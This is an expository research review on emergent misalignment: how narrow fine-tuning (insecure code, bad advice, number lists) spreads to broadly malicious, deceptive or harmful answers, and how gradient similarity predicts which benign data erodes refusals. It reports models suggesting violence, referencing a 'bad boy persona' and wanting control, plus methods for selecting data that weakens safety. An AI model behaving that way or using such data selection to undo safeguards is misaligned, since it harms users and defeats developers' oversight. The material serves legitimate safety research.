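The amount of spread can vary even with the same model and training prompts. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, then measured how often they did so on that subject and on others. They plotted the two rates against each other on a scale that stretches values near 0% and 100%. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a line that was roughly the same for all five models. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar slopes, so Zhang and colleagues' use of LoRA may be a smaller limitation than it seems.

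The slope for unsafe advice depended on which layers were trained. When OLMo 3 7B learned bad medical advice, the slope for extreme-sports questions was 1.15 with only the first three layers trainable, 0.82 with all layers trainable, and 0.69 with only the last three trainable. The pretrained activations were the same each time, so their similarity can't explain the difference. The neural tangent kernel might explain it, because it includes only the trainable weights.

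Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, but spillover often isn't. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models toward each of 24 traits and measured the effect on the other traits. If similarity alone determined spillover, training for cooperation would affect spitefulness about as much as training for spitefulness affects cooperation. But the rank correlation between effects in the two directions was only 0.18 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.56 after reinforcement learning. The best predictor of supervised spillover was the result of the same training on other models, with a correlation of 0.71. A developer might therefore learn more from a trial run on a smaller model than from any similarity score now available.

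Fine-tuning on data with no obvious similarity to harmful requests can also weaken safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on 100 school math problems. On a scale from 1 to 5, the harmfulness of its answers to 520 harmful requests rose from 1.24 to 3.42, compared with 3.86 after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The same math problems raised Llama 3.2 3B's score only from 1.11 to 1.38. Springer and colleagues argue that the curvature of the training loss can lead to weight changes that damage safety, even when the first training steps avoid them. If so, comparing prompts in the original model would not reveal the danger, because it develops during training.

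## Why does narrow training spread beyond its subject?

Fine-tuning a model on answers to requests for a function that copies a file can change how it answers a complaint about a husband, even though the two prompts have almost nothing in common in wording or subject. If similarity carries training effects, the prompts must be alike in some other way, and explanations of emergent misalignment differ on what that is.

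### Misaligned answers from insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Each was answered only with code that contained a security flaw, with no warning to the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. It also gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as suggesting that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. The rate after fine-tuning was about 50% for GPT-4.1, and lower for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-4o.

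The 20% probably overstates the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original team picked the eight questions afterwards because they produced interesting behavior. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of comparison model: some on secure code, some to comply with harmful requests, and some on the same insecure code but with a user who explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. None of them showed similar misalignment. The original insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests, unlike the models trained to comply with them.

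The teaching version is the most informative because its answers contain the same code. Betley and colleagues suspect that the assistant's apparent intent spreads, since slipping a flaw into someone's program is malicious but supplying one on request isn't. The one-step formula gives another explanation. After a request for insecure code, the model already assigns such code a high probability, so its output error is small, and so is every update. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison in which the starting errors are equal.

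The spread also depends on how closely a prompt's format matches the training data. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned on about 15,000 of the results, in which numbers such as 666 and 911 were frequent. Misaligned answers were most common when the test questions had the same structure as the training prompts. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when asked to answer in Python, including models that had seemed unaffected.

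Li, Dai and colleagues varied the format of the training data. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. On ordinary chat questions, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average as the advice versions with the same content. The similarity account would predict this, since the test questions look more like requests for advice than like programming tasks.

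Narrow training can spread beyond its subject even when the training answers are harmless, so an explanation that works only for harmful answers is incomplete. In 2025, Betley, Cocola and others described what they called weird generalization. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, recounts that fine-tuning a model to use archaic bird names can make it take on a broader 19th-century persona and change its answers to questions unrelated to birds.

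### Overlapping gradients

Awasthi and colleagues propose an explanation that doesn't depend on any concept of harm or character. It starts with the fine-tuning tangent space, which is the set of all parameter changes that can be made by adding multiples of the fine-tuning examples' gradients. Gradient descent stays within this space as long as the gradients stay fixed, because every update is a combination of them.

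For each direction within the space, a step of length 1 produces some average squared change in the model's output over a population of other prompts. The tangent-space overlap, γ, is the square root of the smallest of these averages. If γ is above zero, the model can't learn anything from the examples without also changing its outputs on the other prompts.

For a model that is linear in its parameters, the proof is short. Let r be the length of the list of initial errors on the training examples, and let σ be the most that a step of length 1 can change the list of training outputs. To remove the errors, the parameters must move a distance of at least r/σ. They move within the tangent space, so each unit of squared distance adds at least γ² to the average squared change elsewhere. Therefore:

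average squared change on other prompts ≥ γ² × r² / σ²

The toy prompts from earlier illustrate this. Suppose the output on prompt A, which has gradient (2, 1), is 5 too low. Gradient descent changes the parameters by (2, 1), which raises A's output by 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The output on B, with gradient (1, 3), also rises by 5, and the output on C, with gradient (1, −2), doesn't change. If B and C are equally common, the average squared change is 12.5. The bound is exact when there is a single training example, and here it is also 12.5, since γ² is 2.5, r² is 25 and σ² is 5.

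In a nonlinear model, the gradients change during training, and the parameters can drift out of the original tangent space. Awasthi and colleagues show that the errors from both effects grow with the square of the initial error r, while the predicted change grows only in proportion to r. The bound therefore still holds for a small enough r, but with a smaller constant. In this proof, small parameter movement makes side effects unavoidable, although researchers usually cite it as a reason to expect few of them.

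Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with a linear model, a two-layer network and a model with a single attention layer. They first trained each model on data from two populations, then fine-tuned it on 8 to 100 altered examples from one population and measured how much its outputs changed on the other. In one set of experiments, each population's inputs lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces shared anywhere from none to all six of their directions. With 32 examples, the linear model's average squared change rose from 0.003 when the subspaces shared no directions to 0.156 when they shared all six. For the attention model, it rose from 0.006 to 0.149.

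Distance between inputs did not predict spillover. When the second population had the same center as the first but a wider spread, its inputs lay farther from the training examples, yet their outputs changed more. This rules out straight-line distance as a general guide, as Li, Dai and colleagues' result for Gemma had suggested. It provides little evidence about cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

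A penalty on parameter movement didn't stop spillover either. In the attention model, the penalty substantially reduced how far the parameters moved, but large overlap still led to large spillover.

The theory's setting is far from that of the experiments it might explain. It assumes squared loss and few examples, and nobody has tested it on a language model. The overlap depends on the worst direction in the tangent space, so adding examples can lower the overlap but never raise it. With 6,000 coding examples, the guaranteed spillover could be close to zero.

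A more basic problem is that the bound applies only to the size of a change, not its direction. It would hold even if half the answers to unrelated questions became kinder and half became crueler. Overlap therefore explains, at most, why narrow training changes answers to unrelated questions. To explain why so many of those answers become malicious, we need to know something about what the model learned in pretraining.

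### A broad solution that is easier to learn

Becoming generally malicious may be an easier way to fit the data than becoming malicious about one subject, as Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They found one direction in activation space for general misalignment and another for misalignment confined to the training subject. Ordinary fine-tuning led to the general one. To get the narrow one, they had to add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another. The general solution had a lower training loss and held up better when they perturbed it. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

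An invented example shows why a broad change in behavior can require only a small change to the weights. A medical question has activation (3, 1), where the first entry is common to all requests for advice and the second is specific to medicine. A financial question has activation (3, 0). Training must change the weights of a linear head to raise the score for bad advice on the medical question by 10.

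| Solution | Change in weights | Size of change | Medical score rises by | Financial score rises by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 10 | 9 |
| Narrow | (0, 10) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The narrow solution needs a change about three times as large as the broad one, and gradient descent from the pretrained weights finds the broad one. A penalty on changes to the financial score would force gradient descent toward the narrow solution. In this example, the broad solution is easier because the two questions share a large component, which is also why their gradients overlap.

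Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs that combined better broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss, as we'd expect if the broad solution is the easy one.

The timing is harder to explain. In the invented example, the medical and financial scores rise together from the first step. Schreiber and Goldstein saw this kind of coupling with reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared after about 39% of the task on average. But with insecure code, misalignment usually came late, so in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. OpenAI's fine-tuning service gives no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three quarters of the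 misalignment with almost no loss in task performance.

Part of this delay could come from measurement, because a bad answer can become a hundred times more likely and still almost never appear in a sample. But Betley and colleagues also tracked log-probabilities, which would reveal such a rise, as they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The secure and insecure versions first differed in how they wrote code, then began to differ on misaligned answers around step 40. So a narrow solution seems to come first in some models, and the broad one takes over as training continues. But they doubt that early stopping is a simple fix, because the model was still getting better at the coding task after step 40.

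Studies differ on whether the broad solution is the same whatever the training data. Soligo and colleagues report that different harmful datasets led to the same direction, but Li, Dai and colleagues found this only when the datasets had similar formats. In Olmo 3.1 32B, cosine similarity averaged 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

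Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for components that misaligned models share. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5 3B on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how far each head pushed the original model's activations toward the misaligned copy's direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output while the copy wrote its answers.

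| Training subject | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, so the intervention didn't work by breaking the model. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one copy to another, the moved outputs had on average 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving copy's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

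This is good evidence that a few heads account for much of the effect, although it comes from nine test questions and one training run per subject. It doesn't settle the dispute about a universal direction, because all three datasets consisted of requests for advice, and Li, Dai and colleagues also found agreement for those datasets. Tracing the heads of a model trained on insecure code would be a better test.

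### A character learned in pretraining

Pretraining text contains villains, con men and trolls as well as helpful experts, and a model learns to write like all of them. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning can strengthen one of these characters. A villain is more likely than an expert to give dangerous car advice, so strengthening the villain lowers the loss on that advice. It also strengthens the villain's other habits, including those unrelated to cars.

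The OpenAI team looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a few active features out of 2.1 million. They compared the features' average strength on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features that had grown the most, added each one to the original model's activations to see its effect, and narrowed them down to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

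The strongest feature, named the toxic persona, is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. Its growth also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones in the comparison. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

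Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers. The models became broadly misaligned, and some referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Because a reward is a single number and contains no example of how such a persona talks, the persona must have been available before the training began.

The persona explanation fits the version of the insecure-code experiment in which the user requests flawed code for teaching, since supplying it takes no malice. It also fits the bird names, which a 19th-century naturalist would use. But steering shows only that a feature can control the behavior, not why gradient descent strengthened that feature when other changes would also have fitted the data. To explain that, the persona explanation needs something like the ease argument.

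Li, Dai and colleagues think fine-tuning does not simply switch on a general evil persona. If it did, they argue, a fine-tuned model should behave like one instructed to be evil. They compared the two on 2,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. For four models fine-tuned on insecure code, evil answers again became rarer with distance from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.75. With the evil instruction, the average was only −0.08.

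However, that average hides a large difference between the models. Under the evil instruction, the correlation was −0.66 for Olmo and +0.69 for Gemma, so distance mattered in both, but in opposite directions. The comparison rules out a persona that switches on equally for every prompt. A villainous persona could still appear more readily in some conversations than in others, perhaps depending on how similar they are to the training data. On this view, the persona is one of the things two prompts can share, because a coding request and a question about a marriage are both addressed to the same assistant, and training changes the character that assistant seems to have.

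Wang and colleagues' own results are also evidence against a single villainous persona. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Obviously wrong advice strengthened features for sarcasm, and subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement.

### Erosion of earlier safety training

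Narrow fine-tuning may simply damage a model's earlier safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code degrades the internal structures that a model's alignment depends on. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this in their larger set of models. The better aligned a model was before training on insecure code, the more alignment it lost, with a correlation of −0.60 that remained after controlling for model size. They caution that better aligned models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. The correlation may also arise partly because badly aligned models have less alignment to lose.

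The erosion of safety training can't fully explain the spread, because models without safety training also become broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, all in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o. Under reinforcement learning, a version of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one. Erosion predicts the opposite, so this result suggests that safety training limits misalignment.

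Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen coding model straight after pretraining. The resulting model answered every question with code, so they presented their questions as part of a small web application. In that setting, insecure-code training produced more misaligned answers in the pretrained model than in the chat version. They urge caution about the exact rates, because a web page that pops up the message "join my cult" counts as both insecure code and misalignment.

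Erosion of safety training also doesn't explain why insecure-code models mostly keep refusing harmful requests. Safety training teaches models to refuse such requests, so if it were eroding, refusals should weaken first. Erosion may add to the damage in some models, and it is a natural explanation when harmless training weakens refusals, as the school math problems did in Springer and colleagues' experiment. But it can't be the main cause of emergent misalignment.

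### How robust is the effect?

The evidence for these explanations comes from different models, datasets and tests, so they have rarely been compared under the same conditions. Some of the findings they are meant to explain are also less certain than they first seemed.

Misalignment caused by narrow training can be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers. After 35 steps with four examples each, misaligned answers had nearly disappeared, whether the new examples were secure code or health advice. This could suggest that the misaligned persona is superficial.

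Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and the risky advice no longer misaligned it afterwards. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They tested one model and mainly one dataset, and the initial misalignment was real, but their results cast doubt on any claim about quick or lasting recovery that doesn't control for length.

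They also failed to confirm an earlier report that misalignment sets in with a sudden turn in the weights. They saw one turn at around step 200, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers.

Measurement is the other weak point. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* replaces the usual single misalignment rate with separate scores for eight behaviors, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination. The tests exclude prompts on the subject of the training data. Each score is the increase in a behavior divided by the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means every answer shows the behavior after training. The table gives averages over 13 training datasets.

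| Model | All behaviors | Deception | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | +0.2 |

Seven of the eight models became more misaligned, and fine-tuning on good answers to the same prompts had almost no such effect. So emergent misalignment isn't an artifact of eight well-chosen questions. But the effect had no clear relation to model size, which weakens the case that larger models spread harm further. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a loss of ability. The deception scores also make the increases look larger than they were, because the models started with deception rates of 46%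 to 70%. For a model that starts at 60%, a score of 0.43 means a rise to about 77%.

A single rate indicated the overall amount of misalignment fairly well but was a poor guide to what kind it was. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Fine-tuning on insecure code, the training set that started this research, produced an average rate of zero on those questions across the eight models, although it did increase discrimination. An explanation of why a model becomes "evil" may therefore be trying to explain too broad a category. The effects of training on flawed code and on flattery could spread by different mechanisms and still produce the same rate.

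Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed, even though its training ran normally. This may be because only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and LoRA didn't train the components that move information between tokens in the other 48. Frozen components don't contribute to the kernel, so with most of these frozen, a medical question and one about world domination could have little gradient similarity. If that is the reason, training all of the model's weights should produce the misalignment.

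## Does gradient similarity track what matters for safe behavior?

The definition of gradient similarity does not include harm. If the effect of small parameter changes on the output depends mainly on a prompt's format, length or topic, two prompts that share these features will have similar gradients even when only one is harmful.

Suppose a model uses two features, each worth +1 or −1. The format feature is +1 for requests for a list and −1 for requests for an essay. The harm feature is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. A parameter change of a given size moves the refusal score three times as far through format as through harm. The kernel multiplies two gradients together, so format gets nine times the weight:

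K(x′, x) = 9 × (format′ × format) + 1 × (harm′ × harm)

The table shows the scores from kernel regression. Every score starts at 0, and the targets are 1 for refusing and −1 for helping.

| Request | Kernel with the harmful list | Score after training on the harmful list | Score after training on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful list | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless list | 8 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Harmful essay | −8 | −0.8 | 1 |
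| Harmless essay | −10 | −1 | −1 |

Training on the harmful list alone teaches the model to refuse lists and makes it more willing to write the harmful essay. Adding the harmless list to the training data corrects all four scores, including those of the essays, which the model never trained on. The kernel is the same in both cases, but the two lists have the same format, so the model can only fit their opposite targets by distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

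For the two lists, the kernel's eigenvalue is 18 for moving both scores together and 2 for moving them apart, so gradient descent separates the scores at a ninth of the speed at which it moves them together. A model whose kernel is dominated by format can therefore still generalize safely, but whether it does depends heavily on the choice of training examples.

### Which features the kernel favors

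An eigenvector of the kernel assigns a number to each prompt in a set. For the four requests above, the leading eigenvector separates lists from essays. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether the leading kernel eigenvectors of trained networks match features that people can name. A feature also assigns a number to each input, such as 1 if the next word is a noun and 0 if it isn't. An eigenvector aligns with a feature if their cosine similarity is high, ignoring sign. For groups of eigenvectors, Lin measured how much their span overlaps with that of the features.

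Two of the networks were tiny, one with a single hidden layer and the other a one-layer transformer. Both learned to add numbers modulo 29, where sums wrap around to 0 at 29. Earlier research had shown that such networks solve the task with sine and cosine waves, so Lin knew which features to look for. In the first network, a group of leading eigenvectors overlapped with the waves for the sum by 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random vectors. The transformer's overlaps were at least 3.86 out of 4.

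The overlap with the sum was small before training and grew fastest around the time the first network began to generalize. A kernel computed before training can therefore lack a feature that the trained network depends on.

The third network was Gemma 3 270M, a small language model. Lin tested it on 1,024 passages from simple stories. For each of 14 grammatical features, Lin used half the passages to choose the best match among the 25 leading eigenvectors at each layer, and the other half to score it. The score is the chance that a passage with the feature ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.99 for nouns and 0.76 for determiners such as "the". On 13 of the 14 features, the eigenvectors scored higher than the main directions of variation in the activations.

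This is good evidence that gradients reflect more than surface noise, but not that they reflect harmfulness. The grammatical features described the word the model was about to predict, so gradients of the output should pick them up. Harmfulness affects the output only if the model replies differently to harmful requests, which a pretrained model may not yet do. Lin also points out that the results are correlational. Nobody has shown that a leading eigenvector in a large model separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

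### Harmless data that weakens refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) tested this more directly in *What is in Your Safe Data?* by fine-tuning on ordinary data. They looked for the harmless examples that most damage the safety of Llama 2 7B Chat, which complied with none of their 520 harmful requests before fine-tuning. They chose 100 examples at a time from Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions, after filtering out harmful content.

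One method chose the examples whose activations at the end of the answer were closest to those of harmful examples. The other used gradients for the first ten tokens of the answer, scaled to the same norm because unscaled gradients favored short examples. It scored each example by its similarity to the average gradient of ten harmful answers, minus its similarity to the average gradient of refusals of the same ten requests. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model gave a fully harmful answer.

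| How they chose the 100 examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 13% | 8% |
| Activations closest to harmful examples | 71% | 32% |
| Gradients closest to harmful answers, minus refusals | 67% | 53% |
| Gradients farthest from harmful answers, minus refusals | 4% | 18% |
| Gradients closest to harmful answers only | 47% | 5% |
| Gradients farthest from harmful answers only | 53% | 48% |

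The predictions depended on subtracting the refusals. Without that step, the Dolly examples predicted to be the safest were about ten times as damaging as those predicted to be the worst. The harmful answers and the refusals respond to the same requests, so the subtraction probably cancels what the requests contribute and leaves the difference between complying and refusing. The harmless list served the same purpose in the invented example.

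The selected examples had recognizable formats. Matching by activations picked only lists and bullet points from Alpaca, while matching by gradients gave a more varied set. When the ten harmful examples were about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 selected examples asked for lists. When the harmful examples were about hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were math or unit-conversion questions.

He and colleagues then showed that the format itself made the model less safe. Rewriting the answers to 100 random training examples as lists raised the rate of harmful answers from 13% to 56%. They suggest that a refusal depends heavily on its first few words, and that training on lists makes the model more likely to open with "1." instead of an apology. So the gradients did track a feature that matters for safety, the list format, although it has nothing to do with morality.

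Activation similarity was less reliable than gradient similarity. On a set of school math problems, the 100 examples with the closest activations led to harmful answers 18% of the time, and the 100 with the most distant led to them 47% of the time, the reverse of what the method predicts. With gradients, the order matched the prediction, at 53% for the closest and 19% for the most distant. Math accuracy was about the same either way, so a developer could use gradients to choose the less damaging problems.

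More recent evidence is less favorable to both methods. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that examples with the highest gradient scores, examples with the lowest scores and random examples all damaged safety about equally. They conclude that conflicting gradients are enough to break safety but aren't necessary. In their experiments, 100 ordinary examples could raise the share of harmful requests that succeeded from almost 0 to 86%. When nearly any 100 examples do that much damage, there is little difference between them for a ranking to predict. Guo and colleagues did their own safety training, which may have been more fragile than Meta's.

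### When later data resembles the safety data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) varied the safety data instead of the data used in later fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 base models on ordinary conversations mixed with 5,000 examples of safe responses to harmful prompts. One version used the safety examples whose activations were most similar to those of the data for a later round of fine-tuning, and another used the least similar. Both versions were about equally safe before the later round. The table shows how often they gave harmful answers after it.

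| Later fine-tuning data | 7B, most similar | 7B, least similar | 13B, most similar | 13B, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 list-format examples | 74% | 72% | 70% | 67% |
| 100 harmful examples | 67% | 70% | 81% | 76% |
| Alpaca | 45% | 40% | 53% | 49% |
| Chat summaries (SAMSum) | 39% | 36% | 80% | 70% |

Similarity weakened the protection in seven of the eight comparisons, but usually by only two to five percentage points. The amount of safety data often mattered more. Using all 7,774 examples reduced the 7B model's rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca to 32%, lower than with either 5,000-example version.

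We would expect an effect in this direction from the kernel. If training on harmful prompts carries over strongly to list requests, then training on list requests also carries over strongly to harmful prompts. A later round of training that rewards helpful lists can then undo the refusals through the same similarity that spreads a safety disposition.

This need not conflict with the gradient method of He and colleagues, which looks for examples *unlike* refusals. Their gradients include the direction in which training on an answer changes the model, while the cosine between two activations doesn't. An example can therefore share much of its representation with a refusal and still train the model away from refusing.

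Similarity among the fine-tuning examples also matters. Hsiung and colleagues grouped the Alpaca dataset into 20 clusters by activation and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 random examples from a cluster of list requests. The model then gave harmful answers 56% of the time, compared with 41% after training on the 100 Alpaca examples most similar to harmful data. Similar examples push the parameters in similar directions, so their effects add up, whereas the effects of varied examples partly cancel. Some of the damage may come from the uniformity of the data rather than its resemblance to harmful data.

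### The directions that refusals depend on

Gradients can also show which parameter changes would endanger safety. Averaging the outer product of each gradient with itself over a set of answers gives the Fisher information matrix. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel for those answers, up to a constant factor, but its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space. A small step along a leading eigenvector changes the probabilities of those answers a lot.

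A few directions dominate for refusals. Guo and colleagues found that in a model without safety training, the strongest direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. If ordinary fine-tuning moved the parameters in random directions, it would almost never move them far along these few directions.

Springer and colleagues measured how far it does move them. They computed the matrix from 100 safe answers, and if Δ is the change in parameters from fine-tuning and g is the gradient for one of those answers, their overlap score amounts to:

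overlap = average of (g · Δ)² over the safe answers

When all the weights of two small models were trained, bad medical and risky financial advice produced overlaps like those of openly harmful data, while ordinary data produced much lower ones. This supports the idea that gradients identify changes that matter for safety. But the school math problems, which counted as ordinary data, had made Qwen3 1.7B almost as harmful as the medical advice did. The score also failed to flag 100 Alpaca examples, chosen with He and colleagues' gradient method, that made Llama 3.2 3B slightly more harmful than the medical advice did. With LoRA, overlap had no clear relation to harmfulness.

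Squaring also removes the sign, so the score would be just as high for training that made safe answers more likely. Computing the score requires the finished weight changes, so a developer can use it as a warning before any safety testing but not before training.

Springer and colleagues explain how training can reach the sensitive directions even if it starts out perpendicular to them. Suppose a model has one ordinary parameter, u, and one that safety depends on, s. Training changes only u at first, but the gradient on s grows in proportion to u. After time t, u has moved by about t, so s has moved by an amount proportional to t². The loss of safety grows with the square of the movement in s, or t⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16.

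This would explain why safety sometimes seems to fail suddenly. However, the result applies only early in training, and only if the push on s grows in this way. Springer and colleagues didn't measure that growth in their models because it would take too much compute. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, a study of fine-tuned models, disputes the idea of separate safety directions. If it is right, a developer can't protect refusals by blocking a few directions without also blocking useful learning.

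### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, is the clearest case in which gradient similarity differs from similarity of meaning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) closely follow the original setup in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They give a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and have this "teacher" write lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that isn't a plain list and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student then tends to name owls as its favorite animal.

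The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose cats 3% of the time before training and 91% after training on numbers generated by a cat-loving teacher model. Training on numbers from an ordinary teacher left the rate at 3%.

The gradient argument starts from the parameters that teacher and student share. Let q be the gradient of the output on a question about favorite animals, and g the gradient on a request for numbers. One training step on the animal question moves the teacher's parameters by a × q, where a is a positive number. This changes the teacher's output on the number request by a × (g · q). The student then takes a step to match that output, which moves its parameters by η × a × (g · q) × g. The effect on the student's answer to the animal question is:

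change = η × a × (g · q)²

The kernel between the two prompts is multiplied in twice, once for the teacher's training and once for the student's, so the result can't be negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher's trait even if the two prompts have opposing gradients, unless the gradients are perpendicular. If the student had started from different parameters, the two factors would come from different kernels, and their product could have either sign. Over many examples, the effects would tend to cancel.

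Li, Ying and colleagues confirmed in a small network that the shared start matters. They trained a teacher to recognize handwritten digits, then trained a student on random noise to copy only some extra teacher outputs that weren't used for recognizing digits. The student recognized 75% of digits if it had started from the same parameters as the teacher, and 9.5%, about chance, if it hadn't. Noise and digits share no meaning, so only the network's gradients can connect them.

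The experiments show more than the original proof guarantees. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), the proof covers only the student's first update near the initialization it shares with the teacher. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training. Many of the language-model experiments give the teacher its trait through an instruction instead, which leaves its parameters unchanged, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them.

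Still, other evidence suggests that the connection in language models doesn't depend on meaning. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of the model they used to make both teacher and student. If the trait traveled through learned associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. When they gave the teacher its trait by adding a vector to its activations, the original model's average gradient on the resulting numbers correlated with that vector, but its activations on the same numbers did not.

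Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it peaked at intermediate sizes of LoRA's added weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation). After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, Qwen2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training. With no system prompt, the rate was 13%, close to the original 9%. Switching off the trained weights only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt removed most of the effect. When the prompts matched, the number lists and the animal questions had the text before them in common.

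### Choosing a measure of similarity

The evidence favors using gradient similarity to predict whether a particular dataset will weaken a particular safety disposition, provided that the comparison includes the answers and contrasts them with safe answers to the same requests. Developers should recompute it during training, because the damage can begin in directions that don't appear in the first gradients. A low score is only weak evidence of safety, given the failures with math problems and LoRA.

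Activation similarity is better suited to quick screening across many prompts. It takes much less compute, and in Li, Dai and colleagues' experiments it predicted fairly well which groups of user prompts would get harmful answers. But it doesn't distinguish training answers that push a model toward refusal from those that push it away, so it is a poor basis for declaring a dataset safe.

Similarity of meaning mainly helps find openly harmful examples. A person who reads a thousand bulleted recipes or lists of numbers will find nothing wrong with them, but the model may still learn something from them that the developer didn't want.

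## Why can a model recognize harm and still comply?

When a chat model answers a harmful request, its activations may have represented the request as harmless, or represented it as harmful without triggering a refusal. These two failures can produce the same reply but need different fixes. If refusal training spread to every request that the pretrained model represents as harmful, the second failure should be rare.

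### Finding a direction and testing it

The usual way to look for a concept such as harmfulness is a difference of means. Researchers run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, record the activations at one layer and token position, and average each group:

v = (average harmful activation − average harmless activation) / length of the difference

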